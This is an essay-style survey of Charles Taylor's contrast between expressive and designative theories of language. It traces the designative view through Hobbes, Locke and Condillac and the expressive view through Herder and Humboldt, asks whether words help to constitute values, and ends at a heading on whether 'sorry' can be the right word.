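# Expressive and designative theories of language, and whether words help to make values

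## What do the two theories of language say?

Expressive and designative theories of language are rival accounts of how words get their meaning. According to a designative theory, a word has meaning because it stands for an object, or someone's idea of an object, that exists independently of the word. According to an expressive theory, language also makes some of what it expresses possible, because people can have certain feelings, goals and relationships only because they can put them into words. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor contrasted the two theories in the 1970s and has defended the expressive one ever since. The theories differ most over words for what people care about, such as "dignity" or "cruel".

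### A label and a smile

In the designative theory, words designate, or stand for, things that exist independently of them, much as a label stands for the jam in a jar. The jam was there before anyone wrote the label, and a missing or wrong label doesn't change it. Anyone who doubts the label can open the jar and look. Taylor, in *The Importance of Herder* (1995), reduces the designative view to the claim that a word's meaning is what it designates. He adds that the view is ancient and that Hobbes and Locke revived it in the seventeenth century.

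A smile works differently. When a friend looks up and smiles at seeing you, you see that she is glad, without first noting a movement of the mouth and inferring gladness from it. Taylor's contrasting example, which Walker quotes at length in *The Logic of Expressivity*, is a car parked outside an office. The car is evidence that its owner is at work, but you could also go in and see him at his desk. There is no similar way to observe your friend's gladness apart from its expression. Smith's *Expressivism in Brandom and Taylor* quotes Taylor's general formula from a 1979 essay, that "an expression makes something manifest in an embodiment". "Manifest" here means that others can perceive it without inferring it. The embodiment is the perceptible form it takes, such as a face, a tone of voice or a sentence.

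One objection is that people smile without joy and feel joy without smiling, so the joy must be separate from the smile. Walker's example of a friend's personality partly answers this. Her personality shows in how she talks, laughs and even crosses a street. None of these is the whole of it, and any of them could mislead on a given day. Still, it makes little sense to ask to see her personality without any of its expressions, the way one could ask to see jam without its label.

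Smith also thinks that a smile does more than show a feeling. He writes that it may take more than smiling to make a person happy, but that expressing a feeling can change what the feeling is like. This does not follow from the claim that we see gladness directly in a face, because we could see it there even if the face did not help to make it. The expressive theory of language needs both claims to hold for words, which are conventional in a way that smiles mostly are not, and whether they do is an open question. Inkpin (2024), in *Merleau‐Ponty, Taylor, and the expressiveness of language*, starts from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's account of bodily expression, which looks well suited to explaining how language could carry feeling, and then sets out a serious challenge to that account.

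The case that words help to make values rests on examples, and Smith finds three kinds in Taylor's writings. Saying "sorry" at the right moment can open a relation between two people that was closed a minute earlier. Finding the right word for a confused and troubling emotion can turn it into a clearer and partly new one, as when a person realises that it is indignation and not just anger. Some moral standards can convince and move people only because of the way someone has put them. In each case, on Taylor's view, the speaker is not reporting something that was already complete.

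Taylor agrees that plenty of speech is nothing like this. In an interview with DeSouza (2018), he gives "That's a red house" and a meter reading of 5.3 as sentences that leave no gap between the words and the idea. He contrasts them with a moral ideal, such as the sense people may have that they owe respect to every human being, which becomes clearer when somebody works it out as a doctrine of human rights. Even then, Taylor says, nobody reaches a final wording, because people keep moving between the formula and the lives that exemplify it. A reader would hardly know what Socrates meant by saying that the unexamined life is not worth living without the dialogues in which he lives it out.

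According to Tumulty, the philosopher Michael Dummett similarly contrasted the view that language expresses thought with the view that it is merely a code for thought. A Morse code operator has the whole message before tapping it out, and the dots and dashes are only a means of sending it. If speech were like that, a person would have every thought in full before finding any words for it.

### Where the contrast comes from

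Taylor first set out the contrast in "Language and Human Nature", a lecture he gave in Ottawa in 1978 and reprinted in his 1985 collection *Human Agency and Language*. He returned to the subject in *Theories of meaning* (Taylor, 1980), and the 1985 collection includes a longer chapter with the same title. That chapter opens with the remark that meaning can seem deep to the point of mystery, and that a scientific culture resists mysteries. If language is a natural phenomenon like any other, it should be open to investigation, and the only problem is to find the right theory. This attitude helps to explain why the designative theory has lasted, since it starts from objects, ideas and the links between them, none of which looks mysterious.

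Taylor gives the fullest statement of the two theories in *The Language Animal* (2016), where he also renames them. An "enframing" theory explains language within a picture of human life, behaviour and purposes that can be described without mentioning language. On this view, language arises among people who have aims and experiences, and it serves a function for them. A "constitutive" theory holds that language makes new purposes and meanings possible, so a picture of human life without language cannot fully account for it. Taylor also calls the first kind of theory "designative-instrumental" and the second "constitutive-expressive".

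The book attributes the designative theory to Thomas Hobbes, John Locke and the French philosopher Étienne Bonnot de Condillac, who imagined two children in a desert inventing speech out of their natural cries. All three held that the mind has ideas, which represent things, and that people attach words to these ideas. The book attributes the expressive theory to the German writers Johann Georg Hamann, Johann Gottfried Herder and Wilhelm von Humboldt. Herder complained that Condillac had assumed what he set out to explain, since the children in his story already have the awareness that speech requires, which Herder called reflection.

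Taylor thinks the designative theory works well for some uses of language. Keding and Bohmann (2017), in *Introduction to the Book Symposium on The Language Animal by Charles Taylor*, list these as science, legal proceedings, logical argument, and everyday occasions when something depends on unambiguous information. Taylor objects that the theory covers only one part of what people do with language but is treated as an account of all of it.

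### To constitute, to articulate, to value

To constitute something is to be part of what makes it the thing it is. Keding and Bohmann give Taylor's example of a registrar who says "I pronounce you husband and wife". Saying these words in the right setting is part of what makes the couple married. The words don't reveal a marriage that already existed, and they don't cause one in the way that a shout might cause an avalanche, which is a separate event that something else could have set off. Taylor claims that language helps constitute many human concerns and relationships in something like this way, including ones that involve no ceremony.

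Articulation is finding words, or some other form of expression, for a concern that was unclear or unspoken. In a passage quoted by Keding and Bohmann, Taylor describes it as a case where "discovery and invention are two sides of the same coin". This is puzzling, because ordinarily a person either finds a thing or makes it up. Taylor seems to mean that the speaker is answerable to something, since some words plainly fail to fit, but that she properly understands what she is trying to say only when she finds the words that do. Smith stresses that the speaker is answerable, since on Taylor's view there are standards of right and wrong for expressing a feeling as well as for describing a house. So an expressive theorist need not believe that saying a thing makes it true.

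A value is what a person or group considers worth wanting, doing or being, as opposed to whatever they happen to want. A smoker may badly want a cigarette but not think it worth wanting. Honesty is a value for someone who thinks it worth having even when a lie would be convenient.

Taylor has called his own view "expressivism", but in ethics the word usually refers to a different doctrine, the theory that moral sentences express attitudes or plans rather than report facts. Taylor told DeSouza that he adapted the word from Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, who had written of Herder's "expressionism". He changed the ending so that nobody would think of the art movement.

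### Two questions in one

Taylor presents his two families of theory as a single choice. Michael Forster, reviewing *The Language Animal* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that the book attacks two different beliefs and keeps moving between them. The first is that thought, meaning and purpose are essentially independent of language, and the second is that language is fundamentally a means of describing things. Forster points out that someone can accept or reject each belief independently of the other, so there are four possible positions, each with a recognisable example.

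| | The main job of language is to describe | Describing is one job among several |
|---|---|---|
| **One can describe thought and purpose without mentioning language** | Locke: "horse" stands for an idea that the speaker already has | Emotivism: "stealing is wrong" voices a disapproval that the speaker felt before speaking |
| **One cannot** | Davidson: without a language nobody could believe that it will rain on Friday, but "it will rain on Friday" is still a description | Taylor: "sorry" can restore a friendship, which is more than describing, and this way of making up depends on words |

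Emotivism, in the basic version that Smith discusses, holds that a person who calls something wrong is venting disapproval and trying to stir up the same feeling in the hearer. It abandons the idea that moral words describe, but keeps an order that Locke would have recognised, in which the feeling comes before the word. By contrast, the American philosopher Donald Davidson held that there is no thought without language, a central idea of Herder's tradition. Yet Taylor counts him among the heirs of Locke because he explained the meaning of sentences through the conditions under which they are true.

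Forster's objection weakens some of Taylor's arguments. In a chapter on metaphor, for example, Taylor argues that figurative speech can give people a new understanding of the world. Forster accepts this but doubts that it refutes either view that Taylor is attacking. A metaphor could be a kind of thought that a person has before finding words for it, and most metaphors describe something. Taylor would need a further argument to conclude from the importance of metaphor that human purposes depend on language.

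Forster also points out that the word "constitutive" is ambiguous in another way. Language might be constitutive only of people's thoughts, or also of the things they think about. Perhaps nobody could think about planetary orbits without a language, but the planets would still orbit. Forster finds it plausible that language helps to constitute such things as democracy and moral badness, but not the solar system. He suspects that this is why Taylor says so much about morals and institutions and so little about the broader thesis, standard in the German tradition, that all thought depends on language. He thinks this neglect is a mistake, since the broader thesis would be important even if language played no part in constituting things like the planets.

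The broader thesis does not show that words help to make values, though. Even if Davidson is right that a person without language could not think that cruelty is bad, it does not follow that language helps to make cruelty bad or to make people care about it. Stalmaszczyk (2019), in *Charles Taylor's Critical Philosophy of Language*, describes Taylor's distinction between cases where language gives people a reflective awareness of what was already there and cases where it opens them to new meanings. An expressive theory of values has to show that at least some values are among the new meanings. If language only made people aware of values that were already there, words would still be indispensable for thinking about values, but they would not help to make them.

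The two theories differ on whether values are complete before anyone puts them into words. If words only label values, they are. A person who lacks the word "dignity" would then lack only a convenient way of reporting something she already has in full, and two languages with different moral vocabularies would be using different words for the same values. Taylor denies this. Keding and Bohmann report his view that people create values such as equality partly through the language in which they express them, so one cannot treat equality as an object that was "already there". He asked DeSouza whether translating "honour" into Arabic is really the same sort of task as translating "horse". On a designative theory it is, because the translator only has to find out what the Arabic speaker already values and attach the right word to it, though this may be harder than translating "horse".

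## How did Hobbes, Locke and Condillac explain words, including words of value?

Locke, whom Taylor criticises, drew a distinction similar to Taylor's contrast between translating "horse" and translating "honour". In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (first published in 1690; Project Gutenberg edition, 2004), Locke wrote that people who speak of a horse or of iron are thinking of things outside the mind, which supply the pattern for their ideas. When they speak of justice or gratitude, they look no further than the ideas themselves. Hobbes also thought words for virtues and vices were unusual. Both men still tried to fit these words into a theory in which ideas come before words.

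### Words as marks for ideas

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), describes speech as a way of turning a train of thoughts into a train of words. Thoughts easily slip from memory, and a word can serve as a mark that helps a person recall them. When many people use the same words, they can also tell one another what they think, want and fear.

Most names apply to many things. Hobbes held that everything in the world is an individual and that only names are universal. In his view, people call many animals "horse" because the animals are alike in some way. Locke explained how a child learns to use such names. At first she has ideas only of particular people, such as her nurse and her mother. Later she notices that many other creatures resemble them, leaves out what is peculiar to each, and attaches the name "man" to what remains.

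General names also let people reason about more than one case at a time. Hobbes imagines a person without language who compares a triangle with two right angles and works out that its three angles add up to the same amount. He would have to start again with a triangle of a different shape. A person with words notices that the result depends only on the straight sides and three angles, which are why he called the figure a triangle, and concludes that it holds for all triangles. Hobbes thought counting depended on words even more. Someone who could never learn the numerals in order might nod at every stroke of a clock and still not know the hour.

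Hobbes even says that without speech people would have had no society, contracts or peace, any more than wolves do. So the designative theory allows that language makes a large difference to human life, but implies that one can explain this difference by starting from thoughts and needs that people have without language.

Locke was more interested in communication. People cannot see each other's ideas, so they needed signs that others could perceive, and spoken sounds were quick and plentiful. He thought that, strictly speaking, a word stands only for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. A child who has noticed only gold's bright yellow colour will also call the yellow in a peacock's tail "gold". Another speaker includes great weight in his idea of gold, and a third includes its ability to melt. They all use the same word, but each can use it only for his own idea.

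### Two children in a desert

Condillac asked how people could have acquired signs. He accepted that God had enabled Adam and Eve to speak, but thought that a philosopher should also explain how language could have arisen naturally. In an essay of 1746, reprinted in the first volume of *Oeuvres complètes de Condillac* (1822), he imagines a boy and a girl who get lost in a desert some time after the Flood, before they have learned any signs.

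While they live apart, the children can perceive things, pay attention and remember a little, but they cannot control what comes to mind. Hunger reminds one of them of a tree full of fruit he saw the day before. A day later he has forgotten the tree, and hunger reminds him of something else. Once they live together, a child who cannot reach something she needs cries out and strains towards it with her head and arms. The other child suffers at the sight and tries to help. Condillac insists that both act from instinct, so she is not trying to tell him anything and he does not work out what she wants.

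After this has happened many times, the children connect the cries and movements with the feelings that go with them, and can then call them up at will. A boy who returns to a place where something once frightened him can deliberately imitate his cry of fear to warn the girl about a danger she has not met. Earlier, only fear could make him cry out like that. As Aarsleff explains in his *Introduction* (2012) to the essay, Condillac thought that people cannot have knowledge unless they can recall their ideas and connect them at will, and that they need signs to do so.

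Signs and mental powers then improve each other. Condillac compares this to algebra, since people had to think fairly well to invent algebraic symbols, but could take mathematics much further once they had them. Words with no natural connection to what they mean come later. The couple model new sounds on their natural cries and repeat them while pointing at things. Progress is slow because their tongues are stiff, and Condillac supposes that building up many words took several generations.

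Eric Gans, writing in Anthropoetics, objects that if habit alone could turn cries into signs, it should do the same in animals. Herder had made a similar complaint. Gans adds that a deliberate cry is still not a word, since forcing a laugh to get a reaction is more like pretending than talking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Étienne Bonnot de Condillac*, Condillac later came to think that he might have underestimated what people can do without language, and his *Treatise on Sensations* (1754) dealt only with abilities that don't require it.

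Even if the story works, it explains how the children gain control over their thoughts, but not how they come to care about anything new. They want food and safety, and mind each other's suffering, before either has any signs.

### Wisdom or fear, cruelty or justice

Hobbes discusses value words at the end of his chapter on speech. He calls the names of things that please or displease us "inconstant", because such things don't affect everyone in the same way, or even the same person at all times. One man calls wisdom what another calls fear, and one calls cruelty what another calls justice. Besides describing a thing, such names have "a signification also of the nature, disposition, and interest of the speaker". If a general retreats, for example, his friends may call it prudence and his rivals cowardice, and a listener learns something about both the retreat and the speaker from either word.

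Hobbes concluded that nobody should base an argument on names like these. He thought them more dangerous than metaphors, because metaphors are obviously not meant literally, whereas "cowardice" sounds like a plain description. But he thought they still fit his theory that all names signify people's conceptions, because he counted feelings as conceptions. On this theory, a value word stands for a thing together with the speaker's reaction to it, which the speaker had before saying the word. The emotivists of the twentieth century agreed that value words express the speaker's reaction, but thought that they describe little.

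Earlier in the same chapter, Hobbes treats "just" differently, as a short name for a person who observes the laws of his country. On this definition, people who know the law and the facts should agree about who is just, whatever their feelings. The two passages are compatible if the definition is for careful reasoners and the warning is about ordinary talk. But the definition makes the word's meaning constant by removing most of its use as a criticism. Where slavery was legal, nobody could call a law-abiding slave owner unjust without contradicting himself, although people want the word for this kind of criticism.

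### Why killing a man is murder and killing a sheep is not

Locke went further than Hobbes by explaining where the ideas behind moral words come from. He called these ideas "mixed modes", which the mind puts together from simpler ideas for its own purposes, without copying anything in nature. He contrasted them with simple ideas, such as white, and with ideas of substances, such as gold.

| Word | Where the idea comes from | How to teach the word | Why people misunderstand each other |
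|---|---|---|---|
| "White" | Things such as snow and milk produce it through the senses | Show an example | They seldom do |
| "Gold" | People find certain qualities together in nature | Show an example and describe what it cannot show | They have noticed different qualities of the same metal |
| "Murder" | The mind selects and combines ideas that it already has | Give a definition | They have combined different ideas, and have no pattern in nature to check them against |

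Locke says that nature connects killing no more closely with the idea of a man than with the idea of a sheep, yet people made killing a man a separate kind of action and called it murder. They have a special name for killing one's father, but not for killing one's son. In England, killing a man with the point of a sword counted as a distinct kind of act, called stabbing, though he says it did not in a country without such a word. Watching a murder would not teach anyone the idea, because the intention that makes it murder is invisible. A witness might see only a man pulling a trigger. People can even form such an idea before anything fits it. They could have named and discussed sacrilege before anyone had committed it, and lawmakers have often made laws about acts that existed only in their own minds.

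Locke thought the name holds the parts of such an idea together, since nature does not. He called the name a "knot". His example is *triumphus*, the Latin word for a victorious general's procession through Rome. Without the word, people could still have described everything that happened in the procession, but they would not have thought of it all as one thing.

On Locke's account, then, names help to constitute moral ideas as well as label them. But he does not say that names help to constitute what people care about. He says people made a separate idea of killing one's father because they thought it more heinous than other killings and deserving of a different punishment. The word "parricide" helped to make this killing a distinct category, but the horror that made people want the category came before the word.

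Another of Locke's remarks is harder to reconcile with this order. He says that most people learn the names of mixed modes before they have the ideas, and that hardly anyone forms an idea of glory or ambition before hearing the word. If a child has no idea of glory until she hears the word, it is hard to see how she could already have wanted it, though she could have wanted praise. Locke does not draw this conclusion, and he says that the idea had to come first when languages began, but nearly everyone since then has, like the child, heard the word first.

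Condillac largely followed Locke on these words. He thought people can know exactly what "justice" or "wisdom" means because they put the notion together themselves. He also warned against thinking of glory, war and renown as real beings just because people talk about them as if they were.

Hobbes said that nobody could reason reliably with the names of virtues, but Locke thought that ethics could be as certain as mathematics. He argued that people can define moral ideas completely because they make those ideas themselves, whereas they cannot completely define gold. He said it is far easier to settle one's idea of justice than to form an exact idea of Aristides, an Athenian statesman famous for being just, because Aristides is what he is whatever anyone thinks of him.

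However, this kind of certainty would not settle many moral disagreements. Two people could define justice differently and each reason perfectly from their own definition. Locke accepted this, and thought that disputes about honour, faith and grace were only about the meaning of a sound. But two people who disagree about whether honour requires a man to avenge an insult usually think that one of them is wrong about honour. Even if each defined the word, they would still disagree about how the man should act.

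### What the theory explains well

The designative theory gives a good account of how people talk about things they can all observe. Two people with different ideas of gold can test the metal, and Locke says they should, because names of substances have to agree with things as well as with ideas. He also explains how someone can learn the name of a colour from words alone. A countryman who has never heard of *feuillemorte* will understand it if told it is the colour of withered leaves falling in autumn, because he has seen the leaves.

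The theory can also explain why some words are easier to translate than others. Locke notes that translators easily turn the Latin *hora*, *pes* and *libra* into "hour", "foot" and "pound", but that anyone who took the Roman measures to be the same as the English ones would miscalculate. He thought that moral words hardly ever match exactly across languages, because different peoples have had occasion to combine different ideas. So he would have expected "honour" to be harder to translate than "horse", but he would also have expected a patient translator to succeed by listing the simpler ideas that make up each word's meaning. An expressive theorist would doubt that such a list could ever be complete.

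Hobbes and Locke also offer a useful way of dealing with confused talk, which is to ask what idea a word stands for. If a man says that justice means treating people according to law, Locke would ask him what he means by "law", since his idea of justice can be no clearer than his idea of law. Hobbes compares people who take their definitions from books to accountants who add up many small sums without checking any of them. When the total is wrong, they don't know where to look for the mistake.

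### Are Frege and Davidson heirs of Locke?

The theory's claim that a word stands for an idea in one person's mind is much weaker. If it does, nobody can compare his idea with anyone else's, and Locke admits that people usually just assume that they match. The German logician Gottlob Frege rejected this view of meaning. He distinguished a word's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, roughly the concept it conveys. Forster's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the difference with the Greek "Helios" and the English "sun". Both refer to the same object, but the Greek concept was of a divine person who acts for a purpose.

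Taylor nevertheless argues that Frege and his successors, including Davidson, continue the tradition of Hobbes, Locke and Condillac. He recognises that Frege separated logic from psychology, explained words through the sentences they occur in, and distinguished sense from reference. But he thinks they still treated describing as the basic function of language and mainly wanted to make it a reliable tool for acquiring knowledge. Forster agrees, and considers this one of the main achievements of Taylor's book. But he objects that the older tradition's central thesis was that meanings are private ideas, which Frege emphatically rejected. He adds that Frege shared, though less clearly, Davidson's view that thought depends on language.

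Forster is right that Frege and Davidson did not inherit Locke's account of what meanings are, but the continuity Taylor found between Locke and them may matter more for the question about values. Taylor allows that Davidson's account of meaning through truth conditions may work for part of language, but denies that it can explain moral and other cultural meanings. Forster thinks even this concedes too much, because Davidson's model is a person interpreting a foreign language, and an infant has no first language to use in interpreting another.

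Even if such a theory stated exactly when "That was cruel" is true, it would leave out Hobbes's observation that the hearer also learns something about the speaker from the word. It also wouldn't explain why people grouped certain acts together as cruel. Locke at least tried to explain this kind of grouping when he wrote about murder and parricide.

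## What did Herder and Humboldt find missing?

Locke and Condillac tried to explain how people attach words to ideas. Herder thought they had left out the understanding that lets people treat a sound as a word. As Taylor explains Herder's complaint, the two children in Condillac's story already know what it is for a sound to stand for something, and an account of the origin of language should explain how anyone came to know this.

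### A prize essay

Herder made the objection in his *Treatise on the Origin of Language* (1772), translated in his *Philosophical Writings* (2002). The essay had won a prize from the Berlin Academy. According to *Songs of Nature* (Mensch, 2018), the Academy had asked whether human beings could have invented language using only their natural abilities, and if so, how.

Herder agreed that people have natural cries of pain and passion, but he pointed out that other animals have them too and have never turned them into a language. He used the same argument against other theories. Apes imitate and blackbirds copy sounds, but neither has invented words. He thought that even an orangutan with human speech organs would not have invented them.

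Herder's other main opponent, Johann Peter Süßmilch, had argued that God must have taught people to speak, because they could not use reason without language or invent language without reason. Herder replied that the first people would have needed reason to understand God's lessons, and so would already have had language. He concluded that reason and language began together.

This does not explain how either of them began. Jane O'Grady, reviewing *The Language Animal* in Times Higher Education, says Taylor's version of the theory leaves the same chicken-and-egg problem in reverse. Herder assumed that reflection was part of human nature. His criticism of Condillac could still be correct, because showing that an explanation leaves something out doesn't require having a better one. Humboldt later admitted that neither historical research nor speculation could reach the origin of language.

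Mensch adds that Herder objected that Condillac treated language as a tool the children developed because they wanted to communicate. This objection seems less fair, since Condillac insisted that the children's first cries were instinctive. Tani (2024) notes in *Espressione, rappresentazione, giudizio* that historians and theorists still disagree about which of the two men was right.

### The sheep that bleats

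Herder compared the sensations that reach a person's mind to an ocean. Someone who reflects can stop a single wave, pay attention to it, and be aware of doing so. She can then pick out a mark that distinguishes the object from others.

Herder's example is a sheep. A hungry wolf smells the sheep and can almost taste it, and an aroused ram notices only a mate. Animals that have no use for a sheep let it walk past. A human being can want to get to know it. He sees that it is white, soft and woolly, and looks for a feature to recognize it by. Then the sheep bleats, and this impresses him more than anything else about it. When the sheep comes back, he hears it bleat again and thinks, "Aha! You are the bleating one!"

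A wolf might also recognise a sheep by its bleat, and run towards it. Herder's human being uses the bleat to identify what the thing is, whether or not he then acts on it. Herder argued that people can distinguish two things only by using a third, which here is the bleat. He called the bleat an inner word, and thought that the man would have it even if he never spoke. Herder therefore concluded that someone living alone in a forest would invent language for himself.

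Later in the *Treatise on the Origin of Language*, Herder explains why the first marks were sounds. Sight presents too many things at once and the sensations of touch run together, but sounds stand out. A blind man alone on an island would think of the tree as the rustler, the west wind as the whistler and the spring as the trickler. Things that make no noise are harder to account for. Herder answers that feeling underlies all the senses and connects them, which is why some people cannot help associating a particular sound with a particular colour.

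The man on the island has an interest in the things he names. The sheep gives him milk and the tree gives him fruit, which Herder says is reason enough to want to know them. But no instinct determines how he treats them.

### Cheese and three straight sides

Taylor interprets reflection as a sensitivity to whether a word is right. If you call a shape a triangle, you can probably explain that it has three straight sides. A listener may be sure that she is hearing a classical symphony without being able to say how she knows, but she accepts that "How do you know?" is a fair question and that she might work out an answer. Taylor says that a parrot with no sense of whether a word is right would not be describing anything, even if it always squawked the right word.

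Taylor compares speakers with rats trained to choose a door marked with a triangle over one marked with a circle. For the rats, going through the triangle door is right because it leads to cheese. Taylor calls this task rightness, because success in a task defines it. A speaker who calls something a "triangle" is right because it has the features that the word picks out, and Taylor calls this intrinsic rightness.

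Changing the reward shows the difference. If the trainer moves the cheese behind the circle, the triangle door becomes the wrong choice. If someone pays you to call circles triangles, you have a reason to say "triangle", but you know it's still the wrong word because a circle doesn't have three sides.

The rat doesn't need any particular thought about the door to get the cheese behind it. Taylor asks exactly what the rat is supposed to be thinking. It might be "that's where the cheese is", "that's where the reward is" or just "jump here", and any of these would fit its behaviour. By contrast, someone who calls the thing a triangle has said something about its shape, and other people can hold him to it. Taylor makes a similar point about chimpanzees, in a passage that First Things' *Sensitivity to Intrinsic Rightness* quotes. A chimpanzee that signs "banana" only when it sees a banana may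 just have learned which movement of its paws brings fruit or praise.

Taylor concludes that intrinsic rightness cannot be reduced to success in a task. Treating speech as a task, such as describing a shape correctly, would not explain intrinsic rightness in terms of anything else, because "correctly" here already means using words that fit the shape.

Taylor's argument about the rats shows that being right is different from being useful, but it leaves open whether rightness grew out of usefulness. People who hunted or built together may have done better when their words fitted things, and may gradually have come to care about the fit for its own sake. The argument therefore does not settle Herder's question of how language began.

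### Why one word needs others

If using a word requires some sense of why it is right, nobody can have just one word. To explain why something is a triangle, a speaker needs words like "side" and "straight", or at least a contrast with circles and squares. Taylor infers that people could not have built up language one word at a time, the way Condillac's couple do by pointing at things and repeating a sound. Philosophers call this holism, the view that a word has meaning only as part of a language and of the activities in which people use it.

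Holism is also a reason to doubt that a translator could explain "honour" by listing simpler ideas, as Locke would have expected. The list might include shame, insult and courage. If the words for these also depend on contrasts within their own language, the translator would have to explain those contrasts too, and eventually a large part of the language.

Herder's examples don't fit holism very well. His learner hears a sheep bleat, a turtle dove coo and a dog bark, and Herder says there are now three words. In his review of *The Language Animal*, Forster says the *Treatise* still has an atomistic view of language, which treats words as separate units. He thinks Herder moved towards holism in *Ideas for a Philosophy of History of Humanity* (1784–91), which argues that using language always presupposes a grammar.

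Holism can also be too strong. If the meaning of each word depended on all the others, two people who differed over one word would differ over every word, and nobody would share a language. Forster thinks that Davidson's strong holism leads to the absurd conclusion that there are no stable or shared meanings. Taylor's argument about reasons requires only the weaker claim that a speaker must have some related words to explain the one she uses or to contrast with it. A child could learn these a few at a time.

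### Three theses about thought, meaning and feeling

Forster finds a better theory of language in Herder's other works, some of them earlier than the *Treatise*. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Johann Gottfried von Herder*, he attributes three theses to Herder. One is that a person can think only if she has a language, and only what she can express in it. Herder usually avoided the more extreme claim that thought is language.

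Stainton (2013), in *Herder and Pragmatics*, points out that "depends" could mean several things here. Thought might require a spoken language, or only symbols of some kind, such as gestures. It might require them by its nature, or only because of how human minds happen to work. Herder moved between versions, and once wrote that a people has no idea for which it has no word. That claim is too strong if he meant a single word, because people can often express an idea in a phrase.

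Herder also held that a word's meaning is its use, not the object it refers to or an idea in someone's mind. Stainton describes two of his arguments. The first is that meaning cannot be the object, because some meaningful words refer to nothing, and that treating it as an inner idea leads to a dualism of thought and language. The second is that we judge whether someone understands a word mainly by whether she can use it competently. If concepts are uses of words, nobody can have concepts without words.

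Stainton doubts that stating a sentence's use is the same as giving its meaning. Someone might recite "Peter Piper picked a peck of peppers" to show that he no longer stutters, and people regularly say "Are you finished with the paper?" when they want the paper. Neither use gives the sentence's meaning. Use is still good evidence of meaning, though. Forster says that to understand how people's moral concepts have changed, we should look closely at how their use of words has changed.

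Herder's remaining thesis is that concepts rest on perception and feeling, and that people form concepts of things they cannot perceive by extending other concepts metaphorically. If he was right, a system trained only on text might not be able to acquire human concepts fully. He also thought that people's concepts in turn affect what they perceive and feel.

This matters for values because Herder thought morality was more a matter of feeling than of knowledge. He even argued that abstract moral theories weaken the feelings morality depends on. Hobbes could have agreed with this, since he thought people react to things before naming them. But if feelings also depend on concepts, and concepts on words, some feelings may be possible only for people who have language. For example, an adult who can think of an act as a betrayal might feel something that an infant cannot.

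Isaiah Berlin and others credited Hamann, Herder's friend, with the ideas that thought depends on language and that meaning is use. Forster disagrees, saying that Herder held both views by the mid-1760s and that Hamann adopted them later under Herder's influence.

*The Expressivist Conception of Language and World* (Koo, 2008) stresses Hamann's criticism of Immanuel Kant. Kant argued that people experience objects, rather than just a series of impressions, because they combine their impressions in judgements. Hamann and Herder objected that people need language in order to judge, so Kant could not explain judgement without explaining language.

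### Humboldt's activity

Humboldt developed this criticism in *On Language* (1836; English translation, 1988), the general introduction to his three-volume work on the Kawi language of Java. He wrote that language is "no product (Ergon), but an activity (Energeia)". Grammars and dictionaries contain words and rules that scholars have extracted from speech, and Humboldt thought that even writing preserves language only as mummification preserves a body. He saw language itself as the work people repeatedly do to make sounds express thoughts. Children learning to speak therefore develop an ability as well as memorising words, so something they heard long ago and only half understood can suddenly become clear.

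Humboldt also tried to explain how speaking helps people think. A thought begins as an inner activity that might leave no trace. When the speaker puts it into words, she hears them and can then consider her thought as an object. Humboldt believed that something like this happens even in silent thinking, and that nobody could form concepts without it. He also said that a person understands himself only after testing whether others can understand his words, which Herder's solitary man in the forest cannot do.

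Humboldt rejected the view that words merely designate objects people have already perceived. He thought that a word copies the image of an object in the speaker's mind, and that every language therefore contains its own view of the world. In his view, a language draws a circle around its speakers, and they can leave it only by entering another language's circle.

According to Koo, the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that this would cut people off from any world independent of their language, and leave speakers of different languages with different worlds. Koo replies that Lafont treats a language as a closed system, whereas Humboldt describes it as something individual speakers continually change. Humboldt thought that no two people mean exactly the same thing by a word, so all understanding is partly a failure to understand, though people still communicate. His image of the circle encourages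 Lafont's reading, but Mensch points out that Humboldt also thought all languages had essentially the same underlying form.

Humboldt's ranking of languages is harder to defend. He thought that inflected languages, above all Sanskrit, were better suited to thought than languages such as Chinese, and that this affected what a nation could achieve. Mensch notes that Humboldt rejected the ranking of peoples, yet described one people as at the lowest level of human mental development. Humboldt also admitted that scholars know the earliest nations only through their languages, so he had no independent evidence of how people in those nations thought against which to test his claim.

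Forster considers Humboldt's philosophy of language largely derivative, while Mensch argues that it is a real development of Herder's. On feeling, at least, Humboldt went further than Herder had in the sheep passage. He wrote that language reproduces both an object and the feeling it evokes, and that people can find in language things they have not yet felt in the same way. This is close to the claim that words help to make values, though Humboldt gives no example of a value that depends on words.

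He also denied that people began to speak because they needed help. He thought inarticulate sounds would have been enough for that, and that every horde wandering the desert probably had its own songs.

### Did Herder only change the meaning of "word"?

Forster, who translated the *Treatise*, thinks its claim that thought depends on language is "merely verbal" and compatible with the Enlightenment view that thought and language are separate. The sheep passage gives this reading some support, because Herder calls the bleat a word even if the man never says it to anyone. Locke could have agreed that people recognise things by remembering their features. If a remembered feature counts as a word, then thinking does require words, but only because Herder uses "word" more broadly than usual.

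The best reply is to rely less on the *Treatise*. Forster himself finds a genuine version of the claim in Herder's earlier and later works, and Humboldt explained why thinking might require actual speech. Taylor's distinction between a signal and a word doesn't depend on how clearly Herder understood it in 1772, either. But anyone who replies this way should probably give up Herder's claim that a man alone in a forest would invent language, because if the man called the wrong animal "the bleating one", he would have only his own memory to check against.

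### Parrots and vervet monkeys

In the *Treatise*, Herder says that animal languages are completely different from human language. He points out that children who had grown up among bears learned to speak after returning to human society, but no bear ever did. This is evidence that children can learn something that bears can't, but it doesn't show that animals merely react to things.

Forster thinks the evidence is against a sharp division between humans and animals. Charles Darwin observed that parrots do more than repeat sounds, and Irene Pepperberg's research later confirmed this. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth discovered that vervet monkeys use signs to convey information. Herder himself later came to see humans and animals as continuous.

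The vervets are not a decisive counterexample to Taylor, because a monkey's warning may inform other monkeys and still be right only because it helps them escape, much as the rat's choice is right because it leads to cheese. Pepperberg's parrots are a more serious problem for him, because he uses a parrot as his example of a creature with no sense of whether its words are right. He could reply that a bird trained with rewards may have learned only how to get them. But he also says that correlations between an animal's signs and its surroundings cannot settle the question, so he needs to say what could. One test would be whether an animal keeps using the correct sign when a wrong one would bring a bigger reward.

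Taylor could also give up the claim that only humans have this ability, since intrinsic and task rightness would still differ if a parrot understood both. The ability may also develop gradually in children. A one-year-old who says "dog" cannot explain why it is the right word, and may not yet realise that there is anything to explain. If there are stages between a cry and a word, Condillac may have been right to look for an explanation in small steps, but he would still need to add the steps by which the children in his story began to care whether a sign was right.

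### Can "sorry" be the right word?

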